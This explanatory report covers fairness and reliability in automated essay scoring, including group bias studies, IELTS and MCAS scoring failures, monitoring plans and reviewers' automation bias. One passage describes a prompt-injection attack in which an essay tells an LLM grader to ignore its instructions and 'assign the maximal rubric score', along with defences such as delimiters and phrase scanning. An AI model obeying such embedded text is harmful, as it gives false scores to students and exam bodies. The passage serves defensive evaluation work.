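The simplest test is to subtract the human score from the engine's score for every essay and average the differences within each group. If the average is −0.1 for one group and −0.5 for another, switching from human raters to the engine lowers the second group's average score by 0.4 points more than the first's.

A stricter test makes the same comparison among students who write equally well, meaning their essays have the same true score (the average over very many raters). Researchers often use the score the essay received instead, which can make a fair engine look biased.

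Suppose groups A and B have 100 writers each, and every essay has a true score of 3 or 4. Eighty essays in group A and 20 in group B have a true score of 4. A human rater gives the true score half the time, one point too high a quarter of the time, and one point too low a quarter of the time. The engine always gives the true score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score, all essays | 3.80 | 3.20 |
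| Average engine score, all essays | 3.80 | 3.20 |
| Average engine score where the rater gave a 4 | 3.89 | 3.33 |
| Average engine score where the true score is 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The first test finds no difference between the groups. But among essays that the rater gave a 4, the engine scores group B more than half a point lower than group A. Random error in the human scores causes this gap. The rater gave a 4 to 45 of group A's essays, 40 of which deserved it, and to 30 of group B's essays, 20 of which deserved a 3. Group B has many more essays that deserve a 3, so more of its 4s are essays that the rater scored too high by chance. The engine gives these essays the 3 they deserve, which makes it appear to penalise group B.

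If enough essays have two human scores, researchers can estimate how much error the scores contain and correct for it. In the example, when a rater gives a 4, the best estimate of the true score is 3.89 in group A and 3.33 in group B, the same scores the engine gave. An exam body could hardly report different scores to two students because of their groups, but it can use such estimates to test an engine.

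The first test can also miss real unfairness. Suppose a second engine cannot measure an essay's quality but can detect the writer's group from the writing. If it gives every essay in group A a 3.8 and every essay in group B a 3.2, the average difference from the human scores is again zero in both groups. Yet a group B writer whose essay deserves a 4 gets 0.6 points less than an equally good writer in group A. Training can produce a milder version of this problem because, when an engine has little evidence about an essay's quality, using clues to the writer's group can make its predictions more accurate on average.

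The Duolingo English Test checks its scoring models for bias by gender and first language after controlling for the quality of the response, according to *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024), Duolingo's own account.

### Where the differences come from

A scoring engine trained on raters' scores can also learn their biases. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* cites a 2018 study by Amorim, Cançado and Veloso that demonstrated this. Nesbitt has studied whether students lose points on a large-scale test for using features of African American English. She and her colleagues first had to build an index of those features so that they could relate a student's language to the score.

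A language model can also pick up biases from its training on general text, before it is given the exam's rubrics or scores. That text associates ways of writing with kinds of people, and may include far more writing by some groups than by others. Removing the student's name doesn't solve this, because an essay's vocabulary and errors can reveal a good deal about its writer.

The engine may also rely on features that stand in for the construct, such as spelling or length. The formula used earlier to score the essay about phones deducts 0.20 points for each error per 100 words. A student with dyslexia who makes five more spelling errors per 100 words than a classmate would lose one more point, even in a history exam whose rubric ignores spelling. Unusual names could cause similar trouble. *A Latent Dirichlet Allocation approach to understanding students’ perceptions of Automated Writing* quotes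 a student who complained that a writing program gave the names of characters a low score. One complaint doesn't establish that names affect scores, but an exam body could easily test this by changing the names.

Reliance on such features can also raise a group's scores. The Hechinger Report describes a 2012 study in which ETS's engine, e-rater, tended to give TOEFL writers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did. Some of these writers may have memorised well-structured paragraphs, which the raters easily recognised as off-topic.

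The right remedy depends on the cause. Removing the spelling feature would help the student with dyslexia, but it would not correct a bias in the raters' scores.

### The GPT-4o study

In the best-known study of this problem with a prompted language model, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score 13,121 argumentative essays that American students in grades 8 to 12 had written between 2015 and 2019. Expert raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o received the same scoring guide but no scored examples, and neither it nor the raters were given the students' race. The scores were for research only. The figures here come from a June 2024 draft that the researchers shared with The Hechinger Report. *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024) is their journal article on scoring essays without examples.

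GPT-4o gave every group lower scores than the human raters did, with an overall average of 2.8 compared with 3.7. The gap averaged about 0.9 points for White, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 for Asian American students, who averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the raters. The researchers could not explain the extra penalty for Asian American students. They wrote that it "doesn't seem fair" and that, though not terribly large, it was too big to ignore.

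Part of the explanation may be that GPT-4o gave hardly any top scores. Raters gave a 6 to 732 essays, and GPT-4o gave a 6 to three. Asian American students were the strongest writers in the collection on average, so a shortage of top scores would lower their average more. A model that raised its score by only two-thirds of a point for each extra point from the raters would give an average of about 3.2 to any group with a human average of 4.3, whatever the students' race. The first test would then show a gap even though students who wrote equally well would get equal scores.

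GPT-4o's reluctance to give high scores doesn't explain everything. If it were the only cause, white, Black and Hispanic students should have lost different amounts wherever their average human scores differed, yet all three groups lost about 0.9. The draft's authors also adjusted the differences for randomness in the human ratings and still considered the result unfair. An exam body would need to know which explanation was right before acting. If GPT-4o underscored all excellent essays, the remedy would be to correct the top of the scale for everyone.

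The direction of the error also varies between engines. On a reading test, an experimental BERT-based engine from a 2021 competition gave Asian American students higher scores than human raters did. A finding about one engine is therefore a reason to test others, but it doesn't predict the results.

### Later studies and second-language writers

Studies in 2025 gave less cause for concern about differences by race. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared several language models, each given scored examples. Every model except OLMo 2 showed relatively little bias between Asian and other writers. Error rates were similar for both groups on arguments and letters, but differed by up to 5% for various models on commentaries and suggestions. This suggests that not all language models have the gap found in the GPT-4o study. The scored examples may not be the reason, because the models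 and essays were different too.

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, again used GPT-4o and the same collection of essays. They used 5,592 essays on six topics and gave the model three scored examples. They studied gender and first language, not race. In separate sessions, they asked GPT-4o to guess each writer's gender and whether the writer was a native speaker.

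GPT-4o's scores differed little by gender. Its average error was about 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers when it had correctly guessed the students' language background, but slightly smaller when it had not. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's ability to recognise a student's background is related to its bias.

The evidence that GPT-4o can recognize a student's first language is limited. It was right for 82% of the essays on which it made a definite guess, averaged over the topics, but about 90% of the students were native speakers. On five of the six topics, answering "native" every time would have been more accurate. The study also does not show that recognition caused the scoring errors, because an essay with many typical learner mistakes may be both easy to identify and hard to score. The average error counts scores that are too high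 as well as too low, so it does not show that non-native speakers got lower scores.

Gayed's study is larger and uses a newer model, Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays. On the other 12,100 essays, the model's QWK with the raters' bands was 0.702, just above the usual minimum. But within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.33 points on a scale that runs to 5 in the medium band, 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low band.

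For an applicant who needs a high score, the share of strong essays that the engine scores as strong matters more than an average gap. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) takes this share into account by using equalised odds. Under this measure, the engine should give a result to the same proportion of deserving students in each group, and wrongly give it to the same proportion of undeserving students in each group. Plasencia-Calaña found that both trained engines and a smaller version of GPT-4o had problems with bias. In Gayed's data, the model put 86% of the German speakers' high-band essays in the high band, but only 52% of the Japanese speakers'.

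Gayed recognises that the gaps may be partly real. The bands are wide, so the German speakers' essays may cluster near the top of each one and the Japanese speakers' near the bottom. Random error in the human scores would have the same effect, as it did for groups A and B. Under either explanation, the model should appear most generous to the groups with the most high-band essays, and it does. Across the 11 languages in Gayed's tables, the share of essays in the high band correlates with the model's apparent generosity at about 0.94. Even a perfectly fair engine would produce some of this pattern, and without the original scores nobody can tell how much.

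A 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, cited by Gayed, provides independent evidence that some of the German speakers' advantage is bias. It compared the average scores that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and human raters gave to TOEFL essays from four language groups. The model scored all four groups higher than the raters did, and the gap was largest for German speakers, at 0.29 standard deviations. Random human error can't easily explain that gap, because it largely cancels out in a group's average.

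Gayed also checked whether the model favoured languages that were common in its training essays, and found that it did not. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of the 480 essays (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers harshly and Spanish speakers leniently. The mix of languages is therefore an unlikely cause of the differences, but this doesn't rule out bias in the human scores attached to those essays or in Gemma's earlier training. All the models in these studies are more than a year old.

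### Small groups and students with disabilities

Many studies that report no bias were too small to detect it. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a systematic review of second-language testing, found that fairness was the least studied question. Nine studies compared groups, and the median group had 34 people. None compared speakers of different dialects. Of the four that examined measurement bias, two found no significant differences and two found that severity differed for less proficient learners, particularly when the scorer judged a text's organisation.

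If machine and human scores correlate at 0.80, a rough calculation suggests that a study with 34 people in each of two groups has at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 0.43 standard deviations or more. To have the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.10, the limit that Nesbitt and Quesen mention, the study would need more than 600 people in each group. Nesbitt and Quesen recommend deliberately including extra papers from small groups. Casabianca and colleagues mention statistical methods that improve the estimates for such groups, but these methods are not a substitute for more essays.

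There is even less evidence on students with disabilities, and published measurements of how accurately engines score their answers are hard to find. Laitusis, in *Scoring*, treats automated scoring as one of three new frontiers in the fairness of digital tests for people with disabilities. Nesbitt and Quesen ask exam bodies to include students with special education plans in the samples used to train and test an engine.

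Adding one category for disability would not be enough, because disabilities affect writing in different ways. A student with dyslexia may misspell many words, while one who dictates answers may make few spelling errors but write longer, looser sentences. An engine could score the first student too low and the second too high, and the two errors could cancel out in the average for all students with disabilities. Few exams have 600 students who dictate their answers, so exam bodies may have to pool several years' results or have people score all such answers. Human scoring would protect these students from an untested engine, but it would also give them a different scorer from everyone else, as routing does.

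### If the human scores are biased too

Both tests assume that raters' scores are right on average. Suppose raters take half a point off essays that contain features of African American English, although nothing in the rubric justifies it. An engine that copies the deduction passes both tests, while one that ignores those features fails because it scores the same students half a point above the raters. Nesbitt and Quesen acknowledge that comparing an engine with biased raters does not show that the engine's scores are valid.

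The objection is correct, but the comparison is still useful. A university that already relies on raters' scores needs to know whether switching to software would leave any group worse off than it is now. Comparing the software's scores with the raters' can answer that, though it can't establish that the group's scores were fair before the change.

Experiments with pairs of essays can test for bias without anyone knowing the correct score. Editors change only features of real answers that the rubric doesn't cover, such as by replacing dialect forms in a history answer with standard ones. Different human raters score each version, and the engine scores both. If the edited versions get higher scores on average, the scorer is penalising something it should ignore. The method is harder to use in an English test, where grammar is part of what the test measures and experts may disagree about which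 features should count.

Another approach compares essay scores with results from the rest of the exam. Casabianca and colleagues suggest testing for differential item functioning, which occurs when a group does better or worse on one question than other people of similar ability. They would run the analysis first on the human scores and then on the machine's. If a group does worse than expected on the essay in both analyses, the raters and the engine may share a bias, or the group may be weaker at writing than at reading or listening.

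Researchers can also check for bias by comparing scores with later performance. If students from one group regularly do better later than others with the same score, the exam may be underrating them. In *Evaluating validity and bias for hand-calculated and automated written expression curriculum-based measurement*, Matta examined how well hand-calculated and automated measures predicted students' later writing. Matta found no evidence of bias between African American and Hispanic students and called for comparisons with majority groups.

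Later results are an imperfect check on fairness because the teachers who give the later grades may share the raters' prejudices. Random error also distorts the comparison. Among students with the same score, those from a higher-scoring group will tend to do better later even if the scoring was fair, because fewer of them were lucky. A finding is more convincing if both the essay pairs and the other parts of the exam support it, since a rater's dislike of a dialect can't affect a multiple-choice reading score.

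## How automated scoring fails in use

A scoring engine that is unfair to a group is usually unfair from the start, so a study before launch might find the problem. Other failures begin only once an exam is running, for example when students write something nobody anticipated, a supplier updates a model, or an answer key arrives with its answers in the wrong order. A check that finds one of these failures can miss another.

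### Answers unlike the training data

An engine trained on scored answers can learn only from the kinds of answer in its training set. Suppose one student in 5,000 responds to an essay question with a poem. A training set of 3,000 answers, the number Texas started with, would more likely than not contain no poems, but 750,000 students would write about 150. The engine scores any text it receives, so it would still score each poem, and that score could be far too high or too low.

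Routing unusual answers to human raters helps only if the routing rules can detect what is unusual about them. Otherwise the exam body depends on its read-behind. A random 10% sample would include about 15 of the 150 poems, scattered among thousands of ordinary disagreements between engine and rater. Those 15 would not visibly change the average, so someone has to pull out the answers with the largest gaps and read them together. The pattern would be obvious after three or four poems, and the exam body could then search for the rest.

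### Answers written to please the engine

Students and coaches can also produce strange answers on purpose. Critics used to demonstrate this with gibberish, as in Australia in 2018. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested five engines of the time more systematically, ranging from a feature-based program to one that used BERT. They altered high school essays by up to a quarter of their length, for example by repeating sentences or inserting song lyrics, false statements or unrelated lines from Wikipedia. Human raters took about 3 or 4 points off the altered essays on a 10-point scale. The engines took off 2 points at most, and for some alterations they added a point. The BERT engine did no better, even though its developers had trained it to deal with off-topic essays and shuffled paragraphs.

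The raters knew the original essay's score when they scored the altered version, which gave them an advantage. A tired rater who saw only the altered essay might miss a repeated sentence, though probably not the song lyrics. The results are also out of date for language models, because none of the five engines resembles a current one.

Different tricks work on different engines. Under the invented three-feature formula that gave the essay about phones a 3, pasting the essay in twice would lower the share of different words from 0.88 to 0.44 and the score from 3.0 to 2.1. Putting the four sentences in a random order would change none of the measurements, so the score would stay at 3. An exam body therefore has to test its own engine. It can take a few hundred real answers, repeat paragraphs in some, shuffle others and add fluent but irrelevant text to the rest, then compare the engine's scores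 for the altered answers with those of raters who never saw the originals.

Crude nonsense may be less effective against prompted language models because they respond to meaning, but students can manipulate some of these models by writing instructions to the scorer in their essays. In Estonia, Karjus and colleagues added a line to essays telling the model to ignore its grading instructions and "assign the maximal rubric score". With a simple, unprotected prompt, the added line could override the rubric, whereas a feature-based engine would only have counted the extra words.

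The researchers suggest telling the model to treat everything between two markers as text to assess and never as an instruction. This is sensible, but the model may not follow that instruction either, so the exam body has to test it again whenever the model changes. The researchers also expect that a human in the loop would likely catch such an attack. A rater who read the essay would almost certainly notice it, but with a 10% read-behind, nine in ten of these essays would have no human reader. Software can search every answer for phrases such as "previous instructions" and rescore suspicious essays with the suspect sentence removed. If the score drops from 5 to 2, the instruction had added three points.

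Most gaming will probably be less blatant, such as coaching students to write more. Williamson lists gaming among the risks of using AI in marking, although students have always tried to please human raters too, such as with memorised openings. A trick that works on one engine may work on every answer it scores, whereas a coach trying to exploit raters has to allow for thousands of people with different tastes. The exam body can check for gaming each year by comparing the engine's average score with the raters' average on a random sample of answers. If the engine's average rises and the raters' doesn't, students may have learned what raises the engine's scores.

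### Scores that change between runs or versions

In an exam with 100,000 candidates, a model as inconsistent as GPT-5.4 was on the psychology essays would give thousands of them a score that depended partly on which run the exam body reported. The results would look normal because each candidate would have only one score. To find the problem, the exam body has to score the same few thousand answers at least twice and count how many candidates cross a grade boundary.

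Updates are harder to judge because a new version can match raters as well as the old one and still change many students' results. If each version matches the raters on 60% of essays, the two versions could agree on every essay or differ on as many as 80% of them. To find out how many scores change, the exam body needs to run both versions on the same archived answers.

When the testing company ACT introduced CRASE5, a new version of its scoring engine, it published a separate technical report (ACT, 2026) rather than relying on its older studies. The report contains validation results for CRASE5, a comparison of subgroups and an account of how the engine handles condition codes.

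### Drift in students, tasks and raters

A scoring engine can become less accurate without any change to its software because the conditions of the exam change. New students, taught in new ways, answer new questions, and the raters who score the read-behind sample gradually become stricter or more lenient.

If the average essay score falls from 3.2 to 3.0 in a year, the students may be weaker, the question may be harder, or the scoring may be at fault. The exam body can run last year's answers through the engine again to see whether the software has changed. It can also mix some of those answers into the raters' current work without telling them. If the raters now give those answers lower scores, they have become stricter. If students also did worse on multiple-choice questions repeated from last year, they are probably weaker. If none of these checks shows a change, a harder question is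 the most likely cause.

Williamson advises exam bodies to monitor the whole process, including how well the human and AI parts work together. This matters because a widening gap between the raters and the engine could come from a change in either. If the raters have become stricter, retraining the engine on their latest scores could make it stricter too.

### Wrong answer keys at Cambridge English

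Some of the largest failures come from steps such as scanning, not from judging writing. Gewertz (2017) reported that 9,400 of the 600,000 state tests taken in Tennessee in 2016–17 got wrong scores because the testing company, Questar, had not updated its scanning software. About 1,700 of those errors affected whether a student counted as proficient.

A similar kind of fault lasted two years in IELTS, an English test that universities, employers and immigration authorities use around the world. Trained examiners score its writing and speaking sections. Software without machine learning scores listening and reading by comparing each response with a key set by human experts. Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026) describes two faults in this software between August 2023 and September 2025.

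One failure arose when answer keys passed from the platform that held the test to the system that scored it. In four types of on-screen question, where test-takers choose words from a list to fill gaps in a sentence, the keys could arrive in the wrong order. If the right words were "river" and then "bridge", but the key arrived as "bridge, river", a test-taker who answered correctly would get no points and one who swapped the words would get two.

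The other fault involved accents, umlauts and similar marks. IELTS policy is to ignore these marks in listening and reading answers, but the software sometimes gave a correct answer zero because it contained one. This probably affected mostly people who write in languages that use such marks, though the notice gives no breakdown by first language.

| IELTS, August 2023 to September 2025 | Number |
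|---|---|
| Tests processed | 7,786,614 |
| Tests with a wrong score on at least one question | 93,865 |
| Tests with a wrong component or overall result | 63,216 |
| Corrections to component results | 62,794 |
| Corrections to overall results | 21,717 |
| Overall results corrected upwards | 20,602 |
| Overall results corrected downwards | 1,115 |

All but two of the corrections to overall scores were half a band on a scale from 0 to 9. Even a change that small can matter, because many universities and employers set minimum scores for each component as well as overall. In 2,740 tests, the correction moved the person to a different level on the European language scale.

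An independent audit traced the faults to a modernisation programme that began in June 2019. Cambridge English accepted that it had introduced changes without adequate analysis, documentation or testing. It discovered the faults only in September 2025, when it fixed its error monitoring. Test-takers could hardly have found them, since they receive only band scores. Some had paid to resit one section or to have a wrong result reviewed, and Cambridge English later refunded them. None of the reviews had led it to the faults.

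A modest human check could have caught the faults. They affected about 1.2% of tests, so a random sample of 300 tests from the whole period would have had a 97% chance of including at least one affected test. Anyone rescoring the sample with the correct key could have recognized a wrong score on a gap-fill question, whereas errors in essay scores are harder to identify. The checker would have needed the original key, because the scoring system's copy might have contained the error.

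The known harm is small compared with the number of wrong results. Cambridge English identified four people whose visa eligibility was affected by the errors, all of whom later resat the test and met the requirement. It accepted that 19 complaints were about missed opportunities, upheld two and paid compensation. Ofqual saw no evidence of serious harm from other organisations' use of the wrong results, but acknowledged that nobody could fully verify how far those organisations had relied on them. Someone who narrowly missed a university's requirement in 2023 may have changed plans long before the corrected result arrived in late 2025, and may never have complained.

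Cambridge English first planned to raise every result that was too low but lower only some that were too high. It agreed to correct all of them after Ofqual raised concerns and after discussions with universities, licensing bodies and immigration authorities. It has spent more than £6 million on redress and repairs, and in June 2026 it accepted a fine of £875,000. In *Ofqual enforcement action* (2026), IELTS apologises and says it has added controls.

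Regulatory supervision did not prevent the errors. Cambridge English had given Ofqual a formal undertaking in 2020 after failures involving marking and answer keys. According to Ofqual's *CAE undertaking 17 November 2020* (2020), the regulator closed that case in December 2022, satisfied with the steps taken. The new errors began eight months later. A second undertaking (Ofqual, 2026) requires progress updates every two months and a final signed assurance by 30 October 2027. The action plan is confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether the new checks would catch a scrambled key.

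### Misscored essays in Massachusetts

Massachusetts tested its automated scoring engine extensively before relying on it for MCAS, the state's school tests. *Analyzing the Use of Automated Scoring on Next-Generation MCAS Essays* (Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education, 2019) describes a pilot in which the engine rescored answers to one 2017 essay question after students had their results. Its agreement with expert raters was very high. The state then had the engine rescore nearly 400,000 responses from 2018 in the same way.

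The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* sets out the rules for live scoring. In grades 3 to 8, the engine gives each essay its first score, and trained raters add a read-behind score for 10% of responses. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from the engine and one from a person. People score any essays the engine can't, as well as all the shorter written answers.

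In 2025, about 1,400 of 750,000 MCAS essays got wrong scores, according to figures the department gave Boston.com for *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. An elementary school teacher in Lowell had noticed in mid-July that some scores didn't fit the students' essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent in the district, described three of these essays. One score appeared to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

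After hearing of the problem, the state had its contractor, Cognia, investigate and rescore the affected essays. The department also rechecked the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches. It reported that it had resolved the matter by early August.

The Massachusetts education department attributed the errors to a "temporary technical issue", which could mean a lost file, a faulty model or something else. It said the errors affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across those districts is nearly ten per district. Rhode Island uses the same tests under licence. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026), prepared with Cognia, identifies its scoring engine as Project Essay Grade and includes routing rules and quality checks, but it covers Rhode Island's scoring and so can't explain the Massachusetts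 errors.

The department credited the discovery to its checks, which give districts preliminary results and time to report problems. This is a real safeguard that IELTS test-takers didn't have. But it depends on a teacher comparing an essay with its score and being confident enough to object. The official window for reporting problems is also short. The department's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* set it for 6–11 August, four working days in the school holidays, weeks after the Lowell teacher had spoken up. For 2026, the department's *Student Assessment Updates* gave the dates as 5–10 August.

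### What a 10% check could find

Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people check 10% of essays may not be enough for high-stakes results. Checking more essays would correct more scores but would not make a rare fault much easier to see in an average. The calculation below is an illustration that treats the 10% as a random sample of all 750,000 essays, and it does not reconstruct what the state's raters found.

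Such a sample would contain 75,000 essays, including about 140 of the 1,400 with bad scores, and almost never fewer than 100 of them. But those 140 would make up only 0.19% of the essays checked. Doubling the sample to 150,000 essays would include about 280 bad scores, leaving the percentage unchanged.

Suppose the engine and the raters normally give identical scores to 60% of essays and differ by 4 points or more on one in 10,000. Suppose also that the bad scores are 3 points too low on average, that none matches the rater's score, and that half differ from it by at least 4 points.

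| In the 75,000 essays checked | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Identical scores from engine and rater | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| Engine's average score | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Gaps of 4 points or more | About 8 essays | About 78 essays |

Chance would typically move the agreement rate by about 0.2 percentage points between samples, so nobody would notice a fall of 0.1 points. But there would be almost ten times as many extreme gaps as usual. Staff doing the read-behind could therefore miss the fault or catch it, depending on which number they looked at.

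A search for extreme gaps would work less well if most of the bad scores were off by only a point or two, as two of the three Lowell essays appeared to be. Comparing batches might help. If all 1,400 bad scores were in one batch of 5,000 essays, the sample would include 500 essays from that batch, 140 with bad scores. Agreement in that batch would fall from 60% to about 43%, far more than chance could explain. If the bad scores were spread evenly over every batch, comparing batches would not reveal them.

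Replacing the engine's scores with the raters' throughout the sample would still leave about 1,260 students with the wrong score until someone looked for the errors outside the sample.

### A plan for live monitoring

An exam body needs several checks running at once, because each has a blind spot.

| Check | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded answers with agreed scores | Changes in the engine, answer key or software | Problems with answers unlike any of the seeds |
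| Alerts for extreme gaps | Very wrong scores for individual students, including some caused by hidden instructions | Small errors |
| Comparisons between batches | Faults limited to one day, question, school or type of device | Faults spread evenly over all batches |
| Scoring the same answers twice | Variation between runs | Errors that repeat every time |
| Blind human scoring of a random sample | Drift, coaching and general harshness | Rare errors, if staff look only at averages |

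Seeding costs much less with an engine than with examiners, because software scores extra answers for very little. If a fault strikes 1% of answers at random, 300 seeds have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer. For the same chance with a fault as rare as the one in Massachusetts, the exam body would need about 1,600. The seeds should include answers with accents, answers that deserve full marks and answers containing instructions to the scorer. They should also enter through the same screens as students' answers. If staff at Cambridge English had put seeds straight into the scoring system with a correct key, the seeds would have got the right scores while real test-takers got the wrong ones.

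Alerts for extreme gaps can also cover answers that no person has scored. Software can compare each student's essay score with their results on the rest of the test, and can list every long essay that got a zero. If a student did well on the reading questions but got a zero for a 300-word essay, a person should score the essay too. That person should not see the zero first, since reviewers sometimes accept a wrong score they have been shown.

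The answer keys, like the engine, should stay fixed for the whole session. If the exam body has to make an urgent repair, it should rescore the session's earlier answers with the repaired version, so that students' scores don't depend on the day they sat the test.

It should also decide in advance when it will stop releasing scores, because staff facing a deadline will be tempted to explain away an alarm. In the illustration, it could divide the read-behind into 75 blocks of 1,000 essays and stop releasing scores as soon as a block contained three gaps of 4 points or more. At the normal rate of one such gap in 10,000 essays, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 1% of sessions. In the faulty batch, where 14% of the checked essays would have such a gap, the third would appear after about 21 readings on average.

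After a confirmed fault, the exam body should rescore everyone it could have affected, including people who never complained. This is possible only if it has kept the answers, the keys and a record of which version of the scoring system scored each answer. It is harder to decide whether to lower results that were too high. Texas never lowers a score after a requested rescore, which makes sense when the risk of losing points might stop a student from asking. But when the error is the exam body's own, leaving inflated results in place would be unfair to people who competed against those who received them, though some recipients may already have enrolled on a course in good faith. Ofqual's default is to correct all affected results, and Cambridge English gave universities and other organisations details of the changes so that they could judge each case.

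The alarms need testing too. Before each session, staff can load a scrambled answer key into a copy of the system and see whether anyone gets an alert.

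## Automation bias and anchoring in human review

When an alarm sends an essay to a human rater, the exam body can hide the engine's score or show it. Showing it is quicker, and under full human review the reviewer sees the engine's score beside every essay. Whether human review makes automated scoring safe depends on how reviewers respond when that score is wrong. Researchers have described several ways reviewers misjudge a suggested score, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

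### Four ways to misjudge a suggested score

Suppose an essay deserves a 4, and a trained rater who reads it with no score on the screen gives it a 4.

Anchoring moves a rater's score toward a number she has already seen, whether it came from the engine or a colleague. If the screen shows a 2, she settles on a 3 when she would otherwise have given a 4. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A rater with this bias corrects a colleague's mistaken 2 but accepts the same score from the engine. Complacency develops while someone monitors a system that is nearly always right. Early in the day a rater corrects the engine's mistaken 2, but after 400 essays with sensible scores she skims the next one and approves its score. Algorithm aversion is distrust of a score because a machine produced it. A rater with this aversion changes the engine's correct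 4 to a 3, although she would have accepted a 4 from a colleague.

| What the rater sees | Anchoring | Automation bias | Complacency | Algorithm aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A colleague's 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The engine's 2, early in the day | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The engine's 2, after 400 correct scores | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A colleague's 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The engine's 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

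These are pure cases, and a real reviewer may combine several of them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, treats anchoring on a machine's advice as one facet of automation bias rather than as a separate effect. But if an exam body only deleted the words "AI score" from the screen, it might remove automation bias and algorithm aversion but not anchoring, because reviewers would still see the number.

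Studies of advice often measure the pull of a suggestion like this:

weight of advice = (final score − first score) / (suggested score − first score)

A rater who would have given a 4 but settles on a 3 after seeing the engine's 2 has given the engine's score a weight of (3 − 4) / (2 − 4), or 0.5. This can be reasonable, because the midpoint is the best guess if the rater and the engine are equally accurate and make independent errors. It is a problem if the rater moves just as far towards a score that is plainly wrong.

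### The Greek teachers

The experiment closest to exam scoring took place in Greece. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 working teachers to score one short exercise in their own subject. The exercise had five parts, and teachers saw on screen a list of which parts were correct and a score of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and the rest that an algorithmic grading system had.

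The score of 5 was too low in the harsh version, where four of the five parts were correct and the fair score was 8. It was too high in the lenient version, where only one part was correct and the fair score was 2. A computer assigned each teacher at random to one of the four combinations of label and error.

The outcome measure, which the researchers call the grading fairness gap, is the distance between the teacher's score and the fair one, in either direction:

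gap = |teacher's score − fair score|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3. In the harsh version, a teacher who raised it to 7 or overshot to 9 had a gap of 1.

| | Suggested 5 too harsh (fair score 8) | Suggested 5 too lenient (fair score 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, colleague's label | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Average gap, AI label | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

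When the suggested score was too harsh, teachers ended up 0.30 points further from the fair score if the suggestion was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's, which made the gap 22% larger. That estimate adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and background. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%, so the 22% is not a precise figure.

The label made no significant difference for lenient scores. It could still have had an effect, because the interval includes an increase as large as the one for harsh scores. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the effects differed significantly between the two versions when they analysed both together.

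This pattern is a concern for an exam body whose engine tends to be harsh in one part of the scale. LanguageCert's engine never gave full marks, so its errors on the best candidates' essays would be mostly harsh, and reviewers in this experiment were less willing to correct harsh errors.

### The number and the label

In the harsh version, teachers who were told that a colleague had given the 5 were still 1.38 points from the correct score, which they could have found by counting ticks and doubling the result. Leaving every 5 unchanged would have produced a gap of 3 points, so they removed only a little over half of the error. The AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points. More than four-fifths of the error under the AI label would therefore have remained if every teacher had believed that a person had given the 5.

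The 1.38 doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring, because no teacher scored the same exercise without a suggestion. Some teachers may have misread the list or thought the parts deserved unequal weight, and others may be generous scorers. As the news site Silicon Canals points out, a habit of scoring upwards brings a teacher closer to a fair score of 8 but further from a fair score of 2. That habit could explain why the gap was larger in the lenient version, so the table does not show that people are better at spotting harsh errors than lenient ones.

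*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments that compared people assisted by a biased AI with people working alone, though on a task far from education. Participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells. Those assisted by the AI made more errors than those working alone on the one type of image where its advice was misleading. Almost nobody made errors on the other types. A bad suggestion can therefore lead people into mistakes they would rarely make unaided, even when the task is easy.

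### Why the label mattered

After entering a score, each Greek teacher rated its source on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility, from −5 to 5. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the AI label's effect on the gap passed through each belief. The analysis first estimated how much the label changed the rating, then how much the gap changed with the rating among teachers who saw the same label. The product of the two is the indirect effect, and the rest of the label's effect is the direct effect.

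In the harsh version, the indirect effect was 0.218 points through perceived ability and 0.143 through perceived responsibility. The other three indirect effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers divide the first two by the total effect of 0.300 and conclude that ability explains about 73% of it and responsibility about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and each share was calculated from one rating alone. In the lenient version, all five indirect effects were negative. Teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague, and lower ratings were associated with scores closer to the fair one.

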